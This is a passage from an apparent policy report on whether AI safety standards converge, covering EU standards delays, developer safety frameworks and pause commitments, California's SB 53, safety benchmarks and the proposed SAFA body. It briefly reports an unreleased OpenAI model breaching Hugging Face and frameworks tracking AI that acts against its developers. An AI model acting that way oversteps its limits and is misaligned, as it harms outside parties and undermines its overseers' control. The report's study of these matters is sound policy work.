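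The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. Smith describes the committee writing them as the largest anyone in the standards world has seen, with hundreds of experts from 35 countries, and reports heated arguments over its working methods and who could take part. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC set up a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts and aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They also cut the number of stages before publication. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus.

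The EU then postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. In November 2025 the Commission's Henna Virkkunen proposed the delay so that standards and guidelines would be ready first, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Member states approved it on 29 June 2026, as Pala (2026) reported in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*. The change took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the original rules would have applied. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

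CEN and CENELEC's target still left little time to spare, because the Commission has to review the standards after they are published and companies then have to change how they work. Companies that want to show customers they take AI risks seriously can already get certified to ISO/IEC 42001. Many that do will probably keep their certificates after the European standards arrive, particularly if they also sell outside Europe. If they do, the delay will have given ISO/IEC 42001 an established user base, and it will coexist with the European standards without anyone having intended one to replace the other.

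### What company frameworks have in common

Anthropic published the first AI developer's safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) says it hoped to set an example that others could draw on, and many did. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published such policies. Most of the policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe how the company will test for them, prevent theft of its models and limit misuse after release. Most also describe conditions for halting deployment or development and name someone responsible for carrying out the policy.

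The frameworks share an outline, so their contents can be compared. The next table shows which dangers three leading developers track with their own thresholds. The last column shows the dangers that companies must assess if they sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

| Danger | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | EU code (July 2025) |
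|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large-scale manipulation of people | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not separately |
| AI that acts against its developers | Yes | Under study | Yes | Yes |

Every developer tracks chemical and biological weapons, but their lists of other dangers have not steadily converged. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked dangers in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation that September. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has no threshold for cyberattacks, which caused OpenAI more trouble in 2026 than any other danger. It leaves some other harms to Anthropic's usage policy.

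Companies that track the same danger can also set different thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if AI advances as much in one year as it previously did in two, and automation is a plausible cause. OpenAI's highest threshold in the same category is met if a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If automation tripled the speed of AI progress, that would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. Both companies also have a second test, based on whether AI could do the work of their researchers, so they might still reach the same verdict.

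The definition is also hard to settle within a single company. Anthropic revised it in April and again in July 2026. In the July version, Anthropic clarified that the threshold isn't met if progress stays constant only because AI tools make up for a slowdown elsewhere.

### When companies test, and what happens next

Anthropic's first policy called for testing every three months. The company finished one round three days late in the first year, and later extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one had forced staff to test often rather than thoroughly. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Google DeepMind sets warning levels below its thresholds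 so that it can prepare before a model reaches a threshold.

OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for a model whose danger it rates High, and during development too for one it rates Critical. In September 2026 it rated a model Critical for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this model, given suitable tools and access, could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction.

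OpenAI had already paused some of its work. In August it disclosed that it had halted two weeks of training aimed at deployment and was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that this followed concerns about Astra and an incident in which a different unreleased OpenAI model breached another company, Hugging Face. A company can therefore slow down without waiting for its competitors, at least for a while. It's hard to tell how much the framework contributed, since a serious security breach would have been a reason to stop anyway.

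OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023. Rewriting thresholds as models reach them is risky, because a company could relax a rule just when the rule starts to constrain it. The changes OpenAI announced alongside the rewrite were mostly stricter. They included monitoring that adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

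### Anthropic's promise to pause

By contrast, Anthropic removed its unconditional promise to pause when it released Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to stop, whatever its competitors were doing.

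Anthropic called this a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive argued unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged in its policy that this situation had not yet arisen but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

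The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to delay development if necessary in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can contain the risks. It will then match their safety measures.

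Anthropic does not promise to delay when a competitor is close behind and careless, which is the situation it was worried about. The second promise can also easily lapse through no fault of Anthropic's, because a single competitor without a convincing case is enough to cancel it. If five competitors each had an independent 80% chance of making a convincing case, all five would succeed only 33% of the time.

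Critics saw a broken commitment. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that some outsiders concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. In April, Anthropic clarified that it would strongly consider pausing and remained free to do so in any circumstances, as any company is with or without a policy.

In the terms of the adoption models, Anthropic went from being an enthusiast, ready to move first in the hope that others would follow, to being a follower. Followers keep their word if somebody else leads. But if every developer promises to stop only when the others do, they all keep their promises whether they all stop or all carry on.

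### Laws that require a framework

Lawmakers have started to require safety frameworks, which companies once published voluntarily. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they define and test for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect their models from theft, respond to serious incidents, and take account of national, international and industry standards. A developer that doesn't follow its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

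Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must also write a framework and report to the EU's AI Office on each model that could pose the most serious risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Company frameworks themselves served as a foundation for the California and EU rules and for New York's RAISE Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

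These laws push companies to cover the same topics in their frameworks, but SB 53 leaves the thresholds largely to the developers, so two companies can set different ones and both comply. Definitions of catastrophic risk also differ. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Anthropic uses the term for existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A cyberattack that killed 60 people could be catastrophic under SB 53 but fall far short of Anthropic's definition.

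Anthropic has dealt with this by writing separate compliance frameworks to show regulators that it meets the additional legal requirements, including SB 53's. It wants to keep its own policy focused on the risks it considers most important. SB 53 was meant to give every developer one published framework, but it has left Anthropic with several, and an outsider has to read all of them to learn everything the company has promised.

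Within each company, new versions replace old ones. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in less than five months. A single owner can withdraw a document, as the Rainforest Alliance did with UTZ's programme. But frequent replacement makes the companies' policies harder to compare. Anyone who compared Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's in January 2026 would have had to redo the comparison in March.

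### Does a concentrated industry converge?

The comparison of forestry, clothing, electronics and chemicals suggested that an industry tends to settle on one organisation when a few large firms dominate it, campaigners have no formal say and the first standard is lenient. Frontier AI meets the first two conditions, since a few companies dominate and campaigners have no vote on any company's framework. But the first framework was strict, at least on paper, because it included the promise to pause. None of the four industries had that combination, so AI is a useful additional case.

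In forestry, companies that disliked the strict first standard supported a rival organisation with easier rules. AI developers didn't need a rival organisation because each could write a framework to suit itself, and the company with the strict framework eventually loosened it. The result is a common form that each company fills in as it chooses, rather than a single organisation or two competing ones.

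That doesn't refute the prediction, which was about organisations that set rules for a whole industry, not companies' internal policies. The White House accord is closer to what it described, since the dominant companies agreed on brief, general rules that left campaigners out. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards, and there is also a proposal for an industry standards body. It's too early to say whether the accord or the proposed body will become the AI equivalent of the chemical industry's Responsible Care. Governments, which the four-industry comparison largely left out, are the main force against a single organisation. Washington, Paris, Brussels and Sacramento have each sponsored their own text.

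### Has the convergence been downward?

The big developers have weakened their promises about when to stop. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. That April, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than that developer. Anthropic was the last of the three to make its promise conditional.

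SB 53 could add to this pressure, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after the law took effect, but nothing suggests that the law caused the decision. The company gave competition as the reason, and it keeps a separate framework for SB 53, which makes a connection even less likely.

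Disclosure standards have risen. Anthropic's 2026 policy added regular Risk Reports and public goals for its safety work. If a report on its most capable models leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must see a fuller version and publish an assessment. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are better and it could adopt them at similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. The laws raise the minimum too, since California now requires large developers to publish a framework even if they never wanted one.

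Outsiders can therefore learn more than they could in 2023 about the risks a developer is taking, but they have less assurance that the developer will stop if those risks prove too high.

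## Do attempts to unify AI safety testing reduce the number of standards?

Attempts to unify AI safety testing have hardly reduced the number of standards so far. Shared test suites either reuse older benchmarks or exist alongside them. Common software and reporting formats make it easier to compare results, but also to keep many tests. People keep creating new institutions to coordinate the existing ones, but none can yet order another to stop. In the two clearest cases of replacement, the owners of a piece of testing software and of a benchmark of computing speed gave up their own work voluntarily.

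### Shared test suites

MLCommons, an industry consortium, released the safety benchmark AILuminate in December 2024. Version 1.0 covers twelve kinds of hazard, including violent crime, weapons, privacy, defamation and bad medical advice. It has 24,000 prompts, half of them public so that developers can practise and half secret for official tests. MLCommons uses a group of language models to judge whether each answer violates written rules. It then compares the share of violations with a reference share derived from small, openly available models that did fairly well.

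| Grade | Share of answers that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

Suppose the reference models break the rules in 2% of their answers. A model that breaks them in 0.9% is graded "very good". If MLCommons later chose better reference models, with a rate of 0.5%, the same model would be graded only "fair". Updating the reference models keeps the test demanding as models improve, but readers can't compare grades from different years without knowing which reference models were used.

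AILuminate replaced a trial version that MLCommons had published in April 2024, but it has replaced little else. Version 1.0 tests single exchanges with a chatbot, so it can't replace benchmarks for agents, and MLCommons has since added a separate benchmark for jailbreaks.

Stanford's HELM Safety, from November 2024, instead combines five existing benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias. HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and a collection of attacks people tried on Anthropic's models test whether a model refuses harmful requests. XSTest tests this too, along with whether the model refuses harmless requests that sound harmful. Two language models grade everything except BBQ, which has fixed answers. The overall score is the average of the five.

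HELM Safety's average can hide large differences between models. A model that scores 0.95 on four of the tests and 0.55 on XSTest averages 0.87, the same as a model that scores 0.87 on all five, even though the first may be refusing far too often. HELM Safety also inherits the faults of its component benchmarks, including BBQ's tendency to reward general reasoning ability. It does unify the testing procedure, because Stanford runs every model with the same settings and graders. But it cannot replace the five benchmarks, because anyone who uses it is also using them.

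Developers show little sign of treating either suite as the standard. MLCommons and Stanford can test a model and publish the result themselves, so a company may appear in their tables without having chosen to. When developers publish comparable safety scores at all, they tend to pick individual tests such as BBQ.

MLCommons has unified a field's benchmarks before. Its MLPerf benchmarks measure how fast computers train and run AI models, and researchers behind several earlier speed benchmarks helped create them. One of these, Stanford's DAWNBench, stopped taking entries in March 2020 to help consolidate the industry's efforts. Chip makers had a reason to publish MLPerf results because their customers compare them, and DAWNBench's creators had a part in its successor. By contrast, a developer can sell a language model without an AILuminate grade, and most of the people who wrote the 200 or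 so existing safety benchmarks have no stake in AILuminate.

### Software and reporting formats

In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, released a testing program called Inspect that anyone can use or change for free. An Inspect test has a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that sets out how the model should attempt them (for example, with a web browser and at most 50 steps) and a scorer that marks the results. Inspect saves the settings, the model's answers and the marks in a log.

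Common software saves work because people connect each test and each model only once. Forty tests and twelve models might otherwise need 480 separate connections. With a shared program they need 52, and a forty-first test adds one more instead of twelve. This makes it easier to run several tests, but also to write new ones. A companion library offers dozens of existing benchmarks in Inspect's format, including AgentHarm, and authors can add one without persuading anyone to give up the others.

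Inspect has replaced some other testing software. The evaluation group METR built its own system, Vivaria, but later switched to Inspect. METR kept its tasks, so the switch reduced the number of tools but not the number of tests. Other testing programs remain in use, including Stanford's HELM and one from the research group EleutherAI, and they save results in different formats. In early 2026, a group of researchers called the EvalEval Coalition proposed a common format, Every Eval Ever, with converters from several of these programs. This allows results to be collected in one place without replacing the programs.

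Detailed logs matter because even a complete summary can mislead. Suppose an attack succeeds on 98% of requests within 392 tries. Each try may have only a 1% chance of working, or the model may always comply with 98 of 100 requests and never with the other two, in which case its success rate on a single try would be 98%. Telling these two cases apart requires the results for each request and try. With a full log, someone else can also mark the same answers with a different grader.

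Several groups have proposed minimum rules for what to report. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a playbook for outside evaluations that asks evaluators to disclose:

- the system they tested
- the tools it could use and the software around it
- how they tried to bring out its abilities
- the resources available
- how they checked the results.

Proposals from 2026 also include metric registries, which would give each kind of score its own name and formula. SafetyPrompts and OR-Bench could both continue under a registry, but "refusal rate" could no longer mean opposite things in the two.

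These rules are also starting to overlap. NIST has its draft on automated benchmarks, the government evaluators' network has its best-practice document, and OpenAI has its playbook. FS Club's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026) introduces Gealy as the editor of a fourth, ISO and IEC's project 42119-8 on benchmarking and red-teaming language models. The overlap does less harm than it would between tests, because an evaluator who records everything can satisfy all four at once.

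Converters between compatibility standards help old and new standards coexist and can leave users better off. Shared tools and reporting rules work in a similar way for AI safety tests. If a field had 200 tests but reported all their results in one format, readers could find out whether the tests agree.

### Maps between standards

Crosswalks are tables that match the requirements of one standard or framework to those of another. They make requirements easier to compare, as common formats do for results. NIST has published crosswalks from its AI Risk Management Framework to ISO/IEC 42001, to Japan's guidelines for businesses and to AI Verify, a Singaporean testing framework. Matching 15 standards pair by pair takes 105 tables, but matching each one to a common reference takes only 15, and each new standard adds one more.

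Translating between standards through a shared reference saves work but loses whatever the reference leaves out. Suppose one standard gives a company 72 hours to report an incident, another gives it 15 days, and the reference only requires a "prompt" report. Both standards match the reference, so they appear to match each other, and a company that relied on a table of these matches could miss the 72-hour deadline by twelve days.

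*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares developers' safety frameworks with international risk management standards and notes where they converge and differ. A standards committee can use such a comparison to see which company practices are ready to be written into a standard. But the comparison doesn't oblige a company to change its framework, so the framework and the standard both stay in force.

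Listing standards in a database requires even fewer changes to them. In July 2025 ITU, ISO and IEC launched the AI Standards Exchange Database, with more than 700 standards and related publications. Britain's AI Standards Hub had kept a searchable catalogue since 2022, so there are now at least two. A catalogue can keep people from duplicating a standard they don't know exists, but it will do little to stop those who write a new one because they disagree with the existing ones, as the founders of several clothing codes did.

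The Appia Foundation is a more ambitious attempt at translation. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts it, announced it on 17 June 2026 as a "connecting layer" between international standards and the people who check that AI systems meet them. Its specifications will turn general requirements into criteria that an assessor can test. The 13 initial members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Siemens, Mastercard and the testing company Nemko, but not Anthropic.

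Appia's most useful idea is to let companies reuse evidence. Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* gives the example of a recruitment tool. One company makes the language model, another adapts it to assess candidates, a contractor connects it to an employer's personnel system, and the employer's staff choose the settings. Under Appia's plan, each would show that its part conforms and pass the evidence on. If 200 products used the same model, its maker could do this once instead of answering 200 sets of questions.

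This would reduce the number of assessments but add a layer of documents. Clubic reports that Appia builds on the standards of ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC and does not replace them. Clubic also points out that the founders include the suppliers whose practices the EU's AI Act is meant to control, and an insurer whose business depends on certifiable AI. The plan includes an advisory council with members from universities, governments and civil society.

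### Governments testing together

The network of government AI institutes began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its members have run several joint tests to learn how to get comparable results. In early 2025, they tested two openly available models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. A later exercise tested agents, with one strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and another on cybersecurity.

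Translation problems are one reason to test models jointly. A prompt about a crime or a medicine may be harmless in one country and alarming in another, and a language model that grades English well may grade Telugu poorly. An institute testing alone could easily mistake such a grading error for a fault in the model under test. Joint testing exposes the difference and lets the members agree on a method, but each keeps its own tests and decides what to do with the results.

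*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposed a system with several routes to a standard, with the institutes in a central role to keep the routes consistent. Two years later, CEPA, an American think tank, described the political efforts as "a cacophony rather than solutions". It listed a G7 project led by Japan, the EU's AI Act, a UN scientific panel with its own principles, and American evaluations through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A classified benchmarking process had joined the American evaluations in June.

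Computer Weekly's *Singapore pushes for global standard to test generative AI* reports that Singapore is campaigning for a formal standard. A standard for testing methods could accommodate many benchmarks, since it could tell evaluators how to choose, run and report tests without requiring them all to use the same benchmark. The ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, which is responsible for project 42119-8, could develop such a standard. A published standard would gain users if governments or customers asked for it in contracts. Until they do, evaluators can adopt it, ignore it, or follow it while running the same tests as before.

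Roberts and Ziosi (2025) argue in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that it is unclear what to standardise for advanced AI, when to do it, and who should do it. Timing is difficult because methods for testing agents are still changing. A detailed standard might commit testers to a poor method, while a vague one would leave results hard to compare.

### From Hassabis's essay to a standards authority

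The proposal with the most powerful backers came from Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind. In July 2026, his *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called for an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US brokers under government supervision.

Under Hassabis's plan, the body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds on them would count as "frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were public. At first, developers would volunteer these models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, these models would have to pass them before anyone could deploy them in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every three months, dropping saturated ones, and would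 eventually write secret tests. It could coordinate a slowdown if the danger were serious enough. Industry would provide most of the funding, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

This would give AI safety tests an owner with the authority to retire them, which they now lack. Hassabis expects the "frontier" label to bring prestige while testing is voluntary. But once a failed test could keep a model off the market, a developer near the threshold might prefer a model that scored just below it.

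FINRA is a better precedent for convergence than most accounts of the proposal indicate. It was formed in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that supervised the exchange's members. Brokers that belonged to both had faced two rulebooks and two sets of inspectors. FINRA could replace them because the law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to it.

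Hassabis told Axios that the body should take "months" to set up and should ideally be working before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Two days after that report, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described broad agreement among Hassabis, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman on outside testing before release and a single system under American leadership instead of a patchwork of state and national rules. Fortune (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, would also supervise the new body. Fortune added that no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation.

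According to The Information's reporting, as 李 summarises it in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House had drafted an executive order to set up a public-private body, but the order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new regulation. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more.

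On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. The announcement came three days after Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, but the talks had begun before his call. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Hassabis's essay started the talks.

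On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively planned to call the group the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026) also reports this in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The name comes from unnamed people familiar with the plan.

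According to 李, SAFA would support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, work out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The planners had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this, but members of the working group thought CAISI might lack the resources, and some wanted SAFA to add to CAISI's tests. They had not settled how to divide the work.

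SAFA would also resemble the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023 to work on the safety of frontier models. Someone who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. Besides Appia, OpenAI lists eight standards groups or processes it takes part in, from the ISO and IEC subcommittee to an alliance for passwordless login. Most do different work, so the list isn't evidence of eight rivals. But the Forum and SAFA would share three founders and part of a purpose, and none of the reports mentions a plan to close the Forum.

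No public launch had followed by the first week of December. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August and was now Google DeepMind's chair. On 4 December he backed another document, the Dumfries House Principles for AI, at a Buckingham Palace reception attended by executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Under the principles, developers and the companies that use their models should share responsibility for foreseeable harm. The principles are not meant to shape future regulation, so they compete with SAFA more for attention than for users.

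### The "cartel" objection

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made the main public objection. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published two days before OpenAI's confirmation, he accepted that AI needs guardrails but called the leading American companies "a cartel by any other name". The essay is about who writes the rules and whose interests they protect.

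Gomez's best example is the credit rating agencies. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission gave three firms a special status in its rules on how much capital financial firms must hold, but it published no criteria for others to earn that status. The three firms charged the companies whose debt they rated. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. Gomez also cites the exemption from competition law that European car makers won in 1985, on the grounds that cars were complex and dangerous enough to justify letting manufacturers control who sold and repaired them.

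The rating agencies show a risk of official convergence. The three agencies' ratings largely agreed, which made them easy to use, but the agencies were also wrong at the same time. SAFA differs in one respect, because the agencies' power came from government rules and SAFA as reported would have no such backing. The comparison would be much closer if a later law required SAFA's certificates.

Cohere also has a stake in the outcome, since it competes with the companies it criticises and would have to follow rules they wrote, but that doesn't make Gomez wrong. A test that costs $5 million to prepare for is a small expense for Google and a large one for a company of Cohere's size, even if their models are equally safe. Hassabis's proposal would exempt models below the frontier, which protects small developers until they build a model good enough to compete. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source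 developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards might apply to them later.

None of the three companies appears to have answered Gomez directly. The nearest thing to a reply concerns competition law, from which Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the three companies didn't need a waiver to work together on safety. Lawyers had warned that coordination between the big developers might count as restricting output, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies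 that sought exemptions while lobbying for regulation, and warned that this could look like "moat digging".

The legal risk depends on what SAFA does. A common format for incident reports is hard to object to. An agreement among the three leading sellers to delay their best models looks much more like a cartel, even if it would do more for safety. American radio stations once held back from choosing a stereo standard together because they feared antitrust laws, so uncertainty about what the law allows could be enough to keep SAFA's rules weak.

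Gomez instead proposes that the public and governments find the solutions in consultation with industry and coordinate them globally, according to *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026). This addresses the complaint about who writes the rules, but it could easily produce more standards than a cartel would, because several governments are already writing their own.

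### Who could make the others stop

Outside testing changes little if a company can ignore the result. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, told Rubio-Licht that testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as a duty for companies to fix the problems testers find. Similarly, a standards body can end duplication only if it controls something that the users of rival standards need.

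| Attempt | What it controls | What it has displaced |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate, HELM Safety | Their own tests and results | AILuminate's trial version |
| Inspect | Its own software | METR's Vivaria |
| Crosswalks and databases | Nothing | Nothing |
| Appia Foundation | Its own specifications | Nothing so far |
| Government institutes' network | Its members' joint tests | Nothing |
| SAFA, as reported | Possibly the certification of auditors | Nothing so far |
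| White House accord | Six companies' promises | Nothing |

Hassabis's original plan had the strongest means of enforcement, because a developer whose model failed the test could not have sold it in the United States. Other tests would have continued, but a developer with limited time would have put the compulsory one first. SAFA lost that power when it lost federal backing, and Stan notes that its enforcement powers remained unspecified.

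The White House accord, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, emphasizes independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. SAFA, the standards body, could have complemented the accord by certifying the auditors. But on 3 December the White House said that the six signatories would each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. SAFA may not exist by either date. The companies would then choose auditors that SAFA hadn't certified and write controls without its rules, and SAFA would have to work around six existing arrangements or persuade the companies to redo them.

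Governments have more power. On 10 November, Australia announced that it would legislate to make frontier AI companies operating there allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly and publish safety frameworks, with a new regulator and "significant penalties", according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). In the United States, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require developers to submit new models to independent evaluators, and senators from both parties were working on another bill that would let the commerce secretary test models before release, according to InfoCom.

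Each of these could make companies follow a standard, but none could abolish another country's. A federal American law would reduce the number of rules only if it overrode state laws such as California's. An Australian law would add more rules unless its regulator accepted tests that a company had already passed elsewhere. Piper Alderman notes that the Australian government has not yet decided which companies and models the law will cover.

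Coffee and cocoa had four umbrella bodies because growers' labels, brands, retailers and professional standards writers each saw a different problem. AI safety is similarly divided. The big developers want one American-led system for the most dangerous models, Appia's industrial members want cheaper proof that their products comply, and governments want to be able to check for themselves. SAFA, Appia and the government network would each have to neglect its own supporters to do the others' work.

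AI developers, like the chemical companies, are few enough to agree on one body, but most of the other conditions that helped standards converge elsewhere are missing. Running a second safety test is much less of a burden than owning the wrong modem. Most benchmarks have no organisation behind them that could merge with another. Modem makers all accepted the ITU as the owner of their standards, but AI safety has no such body. SAFA's founders would be writing rules for their own models, as Gomez complains, and other countries would find it hard to accept a government institute that belonged to the US alone.

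If large customers or insurers all asked for the same evidence, developers would have the incentive they now lack to produce it, as chip makers did with MLPerf, and no new law would be needed. Appia has a better chance of creating this demand than a group made up only of AI developers, because its members include Mastercard, Siemens and an insurer. But its specifications would first have to appear in contracts, and customers buying a recruitment tool may not ask about the risks that worry SAFA's founders most.
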